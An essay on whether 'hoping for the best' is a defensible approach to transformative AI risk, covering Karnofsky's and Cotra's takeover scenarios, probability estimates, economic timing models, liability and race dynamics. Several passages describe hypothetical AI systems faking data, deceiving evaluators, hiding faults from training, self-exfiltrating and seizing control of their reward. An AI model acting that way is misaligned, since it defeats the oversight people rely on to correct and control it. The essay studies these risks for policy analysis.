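# Is "hoping for the best" a defensible way to manage the risk from transformative AI?

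## What "hoping for the best" means and what it is compared with

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who study its risks disagree about how much more is needed beyond what those companies, their customers and existing law already do. A common expectation is that ordinary pressures will keep the technology under control, because customers drop products that misbehave, developers fix faults as they find them, and safety research grows along with the rest of the field. Critics call this "hoping for the best". Many of the people they criticize would reject that description, and some do a great deal of safety work.

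The default is what happens if nobody adds a deliberate strategy to those incentives, laws and safety work. Judging it requires some idea of how large the change could be, what could go wrong, and what the alternatives are.

### Transformative AI and three kinds of harm

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who was then choosing causes for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed test that a system could pass in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made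 up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of human labour. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. A system could qualify without having a humanlike mind or many of the abilities that people have. Karnofsky put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more.

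Readers tend to picture something smaller than a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution exceeded those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean far less. The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would consist of. This matters in practice because someone who imagines better office software has good reason to trust the market with it.

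*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The harms at issue here fall into similar categories.

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system's help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

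Social disruption comes from widespread, ordinary use of AI, without an attacker or rogue system. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems could not yet do this but were improving in relevant abilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several routes to loss of control, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human pace. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development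 would take a year. The paper adds that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages at large scale without risking the disaster itself.

The record is very uneven across these harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that crime and misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable real harm, while effects on employment and education are building up gradually. The conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The default therefore has a track record on misuse but hardly any on loss of control, and success in correcting the familiar harms is weak evidence that loss of control could be corrected too.

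### Four positions

Passive reliance leaves developers and markets to manage the risk, with no plan in case they fail. Its nearest policy equivalent is the "hands-off" strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and reject. Under that strategy, the US government would impose no requirements on AI companies, not even tests of whether a model can help someone build weapons. Chipmakers could sell advanced AI chips to any buyer, including adversaries. Companies would keep publishing the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download.

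The arguments for hoping for the best are that requirements would curtail innovation and let China win, that export controls would concentrate power, and that open release is safe because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues dispute that AI helps defenders more, because operators of power grids and water systems can take years to install a software fix, and a cure takes longer to develop than the pathogen it treats. Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more in cyberattacks, so the claim that AI favors defenders looks weaker for biology than for computer security.

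Opponents wrote this definition, and they name nobody who accepts all of it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accepts part of it at best. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection to a legal speed limit on AI development, which is that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would shut out their competitors. This is an objection to a particular kind of regulation and does not amount to a claim that markets suffice.

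Incremental management is active safety work done in small steps, each corrected by experience with the last system. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, which argues for iterative deployment, or releasing systems in steps so that developers learn from the use of each one how to make the next one safe. A company that works this way tests its models for dangerous abilities, trains out the faults it finds and reports incidents. Bengio and colleagues record that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Unlike passive reliance, incremental management gives somebody the job of looking for trouble, and the findings are supposed to change the next system.

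A non-default strategy is a plan with stated aims, triggers, responsible parties and enforcement that would not arise from present incentives alone. In the version considered here, development continues as long as it meets conditions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for this in an essay of 30 November 2026. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) lists what he wants from US law, including a risk assessment before each new training run, mandatory testing with a regulator able to forbid a release, and embedded evaluators (independent examiners who work inside a developer with access like an employee's). He would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a different non-default strategy, based on deterrence between states.

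Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. (Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.) The delay would not count as a non-default strategy by itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. According to UA.News, Amodei himself thinks only law would secure general compliance.

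A halt stops all development of more capable systems, at least until someone can show that it is safe to resume. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, calls for an international halt. Supporters of a halt and supporters of conditions disagree partly about how much time there will be to work with near-human systems before clearly superhuman ones appear. In the comments on *the problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that three years of such work would make a takeover by AI about a third as likely. People who expect such a period, and expect to use it well, have a reason to continue under supervision, while those who doubt it have a reason to stop sooner.

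Real actors do not keep to one approach. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might exceed human ability, a proposal that goes well beyond learning from each release.

### How the default could fail without anyone intending it

Critics of incremental management say that it turns into passive reliance when its tests have no consequences. Karnofsky gave the best-known illustration in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. He offers it as a way to picture the danger and says the details are very unlikely to match the future.

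The story begins with AI systems that give customers false information and sometimes offensive replies when answering their questions. The companies train them to stop. The problems become rarer, and some observers conclude that the market ensures safety, since nobody can sell a product that misbehaves. Later systems do much of the research on AI itself. They also do some safety research, but that gets less money and attention and moves more slowly. In new incidents, systems fake data to make their algorithms look better, or break into bank accounts when told to make money. Companies respond as before, by penalising the misbehaviour they catch.

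The number of incidents falls again, but this time the training has mostly made the systems better at avoiding detection. Outside observers would see the same decline if the systems had become honest, so the companies' best evidence of safety no longer shows whether the training worked. Meanwhile the systems spread into finance, politics and the armed forces. Stronger warnings follow and many people demand a halt, but by the time anyone has diagnosed one incident, developers have replaced the system behind it with a better one. Humans lose control of their civilisation, although nobody in the story wanted that and most of the companies tried to prevent smaller harms.

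In the middle of the story, two colleagues argue. One fears disaster and proposes holding back the next model, asking the government to regulate every company, tightening security against spies, and giving safety research a larger share of the budget. The other rejects each proposal, saying that competitors or foreign states would pull ahead. This exchange is the clearest form of the critics' charge that the company runs tests and collects data, but nobody can name a result that would change what it does next.

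The charge is only partly right about actual companies. Developers added safeguards in 2025 in response to test results, so the tests did have consequences, although the releases went ahead. Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes delay out of caution, but it doesn't show that a warning can force a company to do so, because Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so even a company that is fully prepared to act on a bad result might never see one.

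Karnofsky says his own argument is not "anywhere near watertight", and that training by reward and penalty might work as intended. Even then, he thinks the default could go badly. For example, an authoritarian government could steal a leading model and use it to entrench its rule, or AI systems could design weapons that nothing can defend against.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra gave the worry a more exact form in July 2022. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over from humanity if three assumptions all hold:

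- Companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before the models could defeat humanity.
- One training method is enough. In "human feedback on diverse tasks", human judgements and other measures of performance reward a model for success at many kinds of work. Larger models and harder tasks, with no change of method, eventually produce systems that advance science on their own.
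- Safety effort is "naive". Companies work hard on everyday behaviour but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Her reasoning follows one hypothetical model. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a model that understands how its training works can earn more reward by exploiting those mistakes than by being honest. It therefore earns the most by always looking safe and deceiving people when that increases its reward. This does limited damage in the laboratory. Once many copies are at work in the world and humans no longer follow the details, the model can earn more by seizing control of the reward than by pleasing the evaluators. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, the model will probably become more patient.

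The claim is conditional, and people often quote it without the conditions. Let *T* stand for takeover and *A* for the three assumptions together. Cotra argues that P(*T* | *A*) is above one half, whereas the overall risk is

P(*T*) = P(*T* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*T* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Someone who gives *A* a probability of 0.2 gets a little over 0.1 from the first term. Her argument does not settle the second term. She finds the assumption about training plausible, but says she adopted racing and naive effort as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. She expected slower progress and more specialised models than in the scenario, along with years of learning from use, which is close to what advocates of incremental management expect.

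Much of the dispute is therefore about whether real safety effort is naive in her sense and whether real companies race. The news from late 2026 is mixed. Anthropic held back a training run, while Google, as Freedom Bunker notes, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. One company's restraint does not refute the assumption that companies race if another continues past the dangerous point.

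### Three questions about the default

Whether the default is likely to go well is a forecasting question. Evidence can help answer parts of it, such as whether buyers pay for safety, whether companies keep their promises, and whether warnings lead to action in time, but it cannot yet provide a reliable probability of losing control. Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, and Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for risks of this kind.

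Even if the default is likely to end well, relying on it could still be reckless given what people now know. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. By that standard, a default with a 95% chance of ending well would be unacceptable. Someone who thinks that delay would lose many lives, or give a hostile state the lead, may accept a higher risk. Evidence can help people estimate the harm from delay and judge which failures they could reverse. It does not determine how much risk is acceptable, or whether the burden of proof lies with those who want to proceed or those who want to stop.

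The answer also depends on who is hoping. A developer can postpone a training run, though it would lose some of its lead. A government can bind every developer on its territory, but not those abroad. The World Internet Conference would divide responsibility according to each party's actual control over AI systems, access to information and ability to respond. Its review of 24 countries found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for controlling deployment. Evidence can show what each party is able to do and which arrangements are missing, but what each party owes to others is an ethical question. A citizen with no access to the models and one vote among millions may be able to do little except hope, and can hardly be blamed for it. A government that could require tests and chooses not to is taking a risk on that citizen's behalf.

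## When waiting is reasonable and when it is not

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic defence of dealing with problems as they appear. Textbooks told officials to rank their aims, survey every possible policy and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this, because people disagree about aims and cannot foresee the effects of a large change. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, take a small step and watch what happens. Each step tests the prediction behind it, and officials can usually correct a small mistake fairly quickly.

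Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which authorities try to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that anticipation works for hazards people understand, but that using it for unknown hazards diverts resources to dangers that never come and leaves less for those that do. A society that forbids every trial until someone proves it harmless also loses what it would have learned about safety from those trials.

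Waiting is good advice for most of what AI gets wrong today. A regulator who wrote rules for chatbots in 2015 would probably have guessed wrong about their main faults.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error fails for existential risks, which he defined as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Nobody can learn from such an error afterwards, so people have to foresee it. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about alignment in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Once a misaligned system controls important decisions, it will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, so the first critical attempt at alignment has to succeed.

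Bostrom's objection does not rule out learning from smaller failures on the way to transformative AI. Lindblom's method requires small steps and repairable mistakes, and the disagreement is about how much of that path meets those conditions.

### Keeping the choice open

Economists have a more exact account of why permanence matters. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. In an invented example of their reasoning, a dam is worth 10 if the owner of a valley builds it today and 9 if he builds it next year. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances, and he will find out which within the year. Building today is better than deciding now to keep the valley, which is worth 8 on average. Waiting is better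 than either, with an average value of 12.5, because he will get 9 from the dam if the valley proves worthless and 16 from the valley if it doesn't.

Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, but it depends on learning something. An owner who waited a year and learned nothing would end up with a 9 instead of a 10. A delay in AI development is worthwhile if researchers use it to find out how dangerous the next system is, and a loss if they don't. Deploying AI in small steps also has option value, if people can reverse those steps.

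David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that steps are hard to retrace because people can easily change a technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His remedy was to prefer technologies and arrangements that stay easy to correct. This is much closer to Lindblom's approach than to a ban, but it takes deliberate effort, because somebody has to make sure the technology can still be changed while everyone else is building on it.

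### A simple model of the default

These arguments turn on a few quantities, and a formula shows how they combine. It is this report's own bookkeeping, not a result from the literature. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody corrects course, *w* the chance that a warning comes first, and *r* the chance that someone then acts in time. Correction happens with probability *wr*, so the risk remaining under the default is

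*p*(1 − *wr*).

Now suppose that a strategy costs *C* and removes a share *e* of the remaining risk. If *L* is the loss in a catastrophe, the strategy is worth its cost when

*C* < *e* · *p*(1 − *wr*) · *L*.

The table works through three cases with *e* = 0.3.

| Case | *p* | *w* | *r* | Remaining risk | Most the strategy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, weak correction | 5% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.05% of *L* |
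| High risk, strong correction | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.285% of *L* |
| Low risk, very strong correction | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.01% | about 0.003% of *L* |

The remaining risk differs about 360-fold between the first and last cases. Most of that comes from *p*, which differs by a factor of 50, while better correction accounts for a factor of about seven. The middle row still gives supporters of incremental management a real argument, because reliable warnings and prompt responses remove nearly three quarters of the remaining risk without any change in the underlying danger. But both have to improve, since even if a warning were certain, a 2.5% risk would remain if people had only a 50% chance of acting on it in time.

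Percentages of *L* are easier to picture in dollars. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Stanford economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, if the catastrophe kills everyone, the strategy is worth a one-time payment of up to $105,000 per person in the first row and about $290 in the last.

The formula leaves out a lot. It treats danger and correction as independent, although systems that hide their faults would be both more dangerous and less likely to give warning. Suppose people are equally likely to face a 9% danger that they correct 10% of the time or a 1% danger that they correct 50% of the time. The averages are the same as in the first row, but the true remaining risk is 4.3%, not 3.5%. The formula also has no dates, so it cannot show the option value of waiting or the harm from acting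 late. A strategy might work by raising *w* or *r*, or it might backfire and make *e* negative. A single *L* also does not show who bears the loss or how much worse extinction is than a recoverable disaster.

### What the economic models recommend

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption at a rate *g* but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δ*T*). In his model, society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches *g*/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so this ratio starts at roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from consuming more.

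With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/δ is 10. How soon people reach that point depends on risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit, and society stops after four and a half years at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/δ falls to 5, which is below the current value of life, and nobody should start running the AI. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up".

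The caution at higher γ disappears if AI also saves lives. Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does, and a death from cancer counts as much as a death caused by AI. In slides from November 2025, Jones reports that even at γ = 3 people should accept a 25% risk if success would halve mortality. Much of the economic case for moving fast therefore depends on medical progress rather than greater wealth.

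Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious answer. They compare 1.75% annual growth without transformative AI with much faster growth, 30% in their baseline, under an AI that has taken over decision-making. With risk aversion of 2 and a 3% discount rate on future well-being, a planner acting for humanity should go ahead with such an AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about one in 100,000. With risk aversion of 1, the limit rises to 45%.

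That gap of about 40,000 times arises because the paper's thresholds imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life is no better than death. At a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using Jones's value in the paper's baseline, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.001% to about 8%. The one-in-100,000 limit mostly reflects an implausible value for life, so it is a poor guide to how careful a government should be.

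Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the pace of adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but may cause a disaster, and some sectors cannot give it up afterwards. Society learns over time how likely the disaster is. Jones summarises the result as showing that delay can be best when the harms are partly irreversible, which is also Arrow and Fisher's argument. Adoption should start slowly and speed up as experience accumulates. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Firms adopt too fast when they don't bear all the damage.

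Results in this field are fragile. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model, then found in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden cases in which pausing was the best choice.

The models' results are more consistent on spending. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. For AI, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight, though the right amount depends on how effectively the money reduces the risk. Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even with risk aversion of 1. That is a share of the enormous income that aligned AI would bring, so it is a poor guide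 to a budget today. Jones's 1% is easier to apply, and comes to about $270 billion a year for the United States. By comparison, one estimate that Growiec and Prettner quote puts world spending on reducing catastrophic AI risk at about $50 million in 2020. Even if that had since grown a hundredfold, it would be about $5 billion.

### Where the probabilities come from

None of these models can supply *p*. The most transparent attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six claims about the period to 2070, gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplies:

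1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans and understand what power would let them do.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage, on the order of $1 trillion.
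5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The product was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Breaking up the question lets a critic say which step is wrong, but small changes in each step's probability change the product a lot. Six steps at 60% each give about 5%, and six at 70% give about 12%. Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable and the claims imprecise. Using his 5% as *p* in the formula above would also count corrections twice, because his fifth step already allows for people noticing the problem and correcting it. The 5% is an estimate of the remaining risk, *p*(1 − *wr*), from this one danger.

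Surveys gather more opinions, but often on a different question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments kept to existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

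"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk above or below 10%. The categories also overlap, so their estimates can't simply be added. The study is strong evidence that specialists expect serious harm soon, but weak evidence about extinction.

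Its comparison of two futures is more useful here. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, and none fell to 5% or below. For dangerous capabilities, this implies that *e* is at most about 0.53. The experts thought these mitigations would help but still leave a lot of risk.

Specialist forecasters tend to give lower figures for extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a tournament in which such forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Growiec and Prettner report that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus in February 2025 was 9% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 8 percentage points. Metaculus's scoring favours predictions of survival, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival will never be penalised. None of these estimates has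 a track record, since the event has never happened.

Some decisions don't require a better estimate of *p*. At *p* = 1%, with the weak correction of the first case, the strategy is still worth about $21,000 per person. Testing, security and safety research cost far less than that, so people who disagree widely about *p* can agree to fund them if they expect them to work. A delay of several years may cost far more, so whether to accept one depends on *p*.

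### What precaution costs

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong duty to avoid risk gives no guidance, because every choice carries risk. A rule that blocks a new drug protects people from its side effects and leaves others to die of the disease. Taken literally, the duty forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein still accepts precaution against catastrophes, as long as regulators also count the dangers their precautions create.

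If AI is delayed, people may die whom it could have saved. Bostrom, who warned against trial and error in 2002, has since tried to measure this loss. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine could hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

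A delay can also make the launch safer. If the initial risk is *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *s*, Bostrom's simplest timing model gives the best wait as

*t* = (1/*s*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. He sets them at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. From a risk of 20% that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of about three years and a launch at nearly 10% risk. From 5% it recommends launching immediately, because a year's work would remove one percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people died waiting.

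Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for short delays. The world's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the population. He gets the larger figure by spreading a 40-year life expectancy evenly, as if a child were as likely to die this year as an 80-year-old. With a death rate of 0.8%, the same formula gives a recommended wait of about two years when the initial risk is 5%. The medical harm from delay is still very large, but it supports less haste than his simplest model suggests.

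Bostrom also counts only people alive now, and he warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgement would need other considerations. If future generations count, ordinary deaths matter less and extinction matters far more. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds by more than that year's chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Binder (2021) found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even on that view. He added that selfish people who want to survive should accept a higher risk. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom points out, so a comfortable government that chooses delay is partly deciding on their behalf.

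Precaution can also give power to the wrong people. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including rivals who carry on. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A worldwide ban would need a strong enforcement apparatus, which governments could use for other purposes. A pause that comes too early may look pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to stop when it would help. These are possibilities without estimated probabilities, and they count more against a long global ban than against compulsory testing.

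Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is more guarded. Bostrom would move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work), and then often pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, so each month of work would improve safety more. But testing during the pause helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. They would have to hold back their most valuable product just as it became ready, and Bostrom thinks any developer's lead is a few months at most. Even this argument for speed therefore requires a plan for pausing, and competition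 alone is unlikely to produce one.

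## How far markets, liability and insurance make developers pay for safety

Competition gives developers some reasons for caution. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers, staff or lawsuits, and its insurer can raise its premium or refuse cover. Even a company that cares only about profit will pay for prevention if it costs less than those losses. Hoping for the best relies heavily on this mechanism.

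Markets, liability and insurance can make a developer take a precaution only if somebody outside its management notices a danger and connects it with the developer's product. That person must then be able to impose a loss on the developer by buying elsewhere, quitting, suing or charging more for insurance. Managers must also expect the loss to exceed the cost of the precaution, and expect it early enough to change what they do.

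### Faults that customers can punish

Markets give developers a reason to stop their models from inventing facts. A business that finds its chatbot describing nonexistent company policies to customers knows which product is at fault and can switch to another. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that unreliability has slowed the use of AI in high-stakes work such as core financial activities, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a substantial advantage. Because this kind of safety is part of a product's quality, developers spend heavily on it without any legal duty to do so.

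Competition can even lead firms to spend too much on safety. In some models that Trout reviews, firms with very similar products compete for customers on safety and end up spending more than the extra safety is worth. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market in which one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally led the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier could spend too little because it did not collect the full value of a safer model, and frontier developers are often in the supplier's position.

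Customers have less reason to punish a developer for harm to people outside the transaction, which economists call an externality. In one of Trout's examples, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case they can't take their business elsewhere. Buyers also cannot easily reward protection against rare disasters, because a model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one each year would look the same as a perfectly safe model to nearly everyone who used it.

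A scandal can partly fill the gap, since customers and employees may leave a company that has hurt strangers, but only if someone traces the harm to the company. If a criminal writes malicious software with a chatbot's help and nobody finds the conversation, the developer loses nothing. Research that Trout reviews finds that reputation constrains firms less as competition increases. A disaster at one company could also damage trust in all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so the company at fault would bear only part of the commercial cost.

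Trout concludes that developers neglect rare catastrophes. He cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous abilities or running them after release, and OpenAI's closure of its team for controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples included biased decisions, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a much higher one. The survey is weak evidence about spending because it measures what researchers want. The press reports are more direct evidence of what companies do, but they cover only a handful of cases.

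### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $50 trillion in losses. The expected loss to society is $500 billion a year. The shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion, or 2% of the damage, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion a year. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $250 billion a year to society but at most $5 billion a year to them. If it costs $20 billion a year, a company that follows its shareholders' financial interest will not take it. If victims could prove their case only half the time, and the company lost nothing otherwise, the shareholders' expected share of the damage would fall to at most 1%.

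Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it causes. Fear of losing future business does not add to the company's financial incentive, because the $1 trillion price already includes the profits that investors expect. The 2% describes only that financial incentive, and executives may also care about their own lives and other people's.

The prospect of bankruptcy can also encourage prevention. If an accident would bankrupt a company, the money it spends on prevention could otherwise have gone to the victims, which makes prevention cheaper for its owners. This effect is small for unlikely disasters, because the company probably won't have to pay any victims. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental damage that firms take too little care when they can't afford to pay for the harm they cause, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps.

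He then asks whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could. In 2025 several start-ups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money. Anthropic's position has since improved. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the company has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

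Trout had earlier treated judgment-proofness as the main problem, but to his surprise he concludes that it is a smaller one than the race for market share. His conclusion holds for accidents of the size he considers. A $50 trillion catastrophe would be 2,500 times larger, and no company could pay for it.

### A race in which caution loses

The standard model of that race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

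A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win taken from a rival is worth *se*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

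*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). The table gives results from the paper's formulas at μ = 1, where the strongest possible team's whole advantage over the weakest is equal to the cost of complete safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
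| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two, each is less likely to win at its present level of safety, so it gives up less by taking a risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting the same resources among more companies also shifts them toward speed. In the 2013 paper, however, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3% if capability matters much more than risk-taking (say μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own strength. Only weak teams cut safety under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

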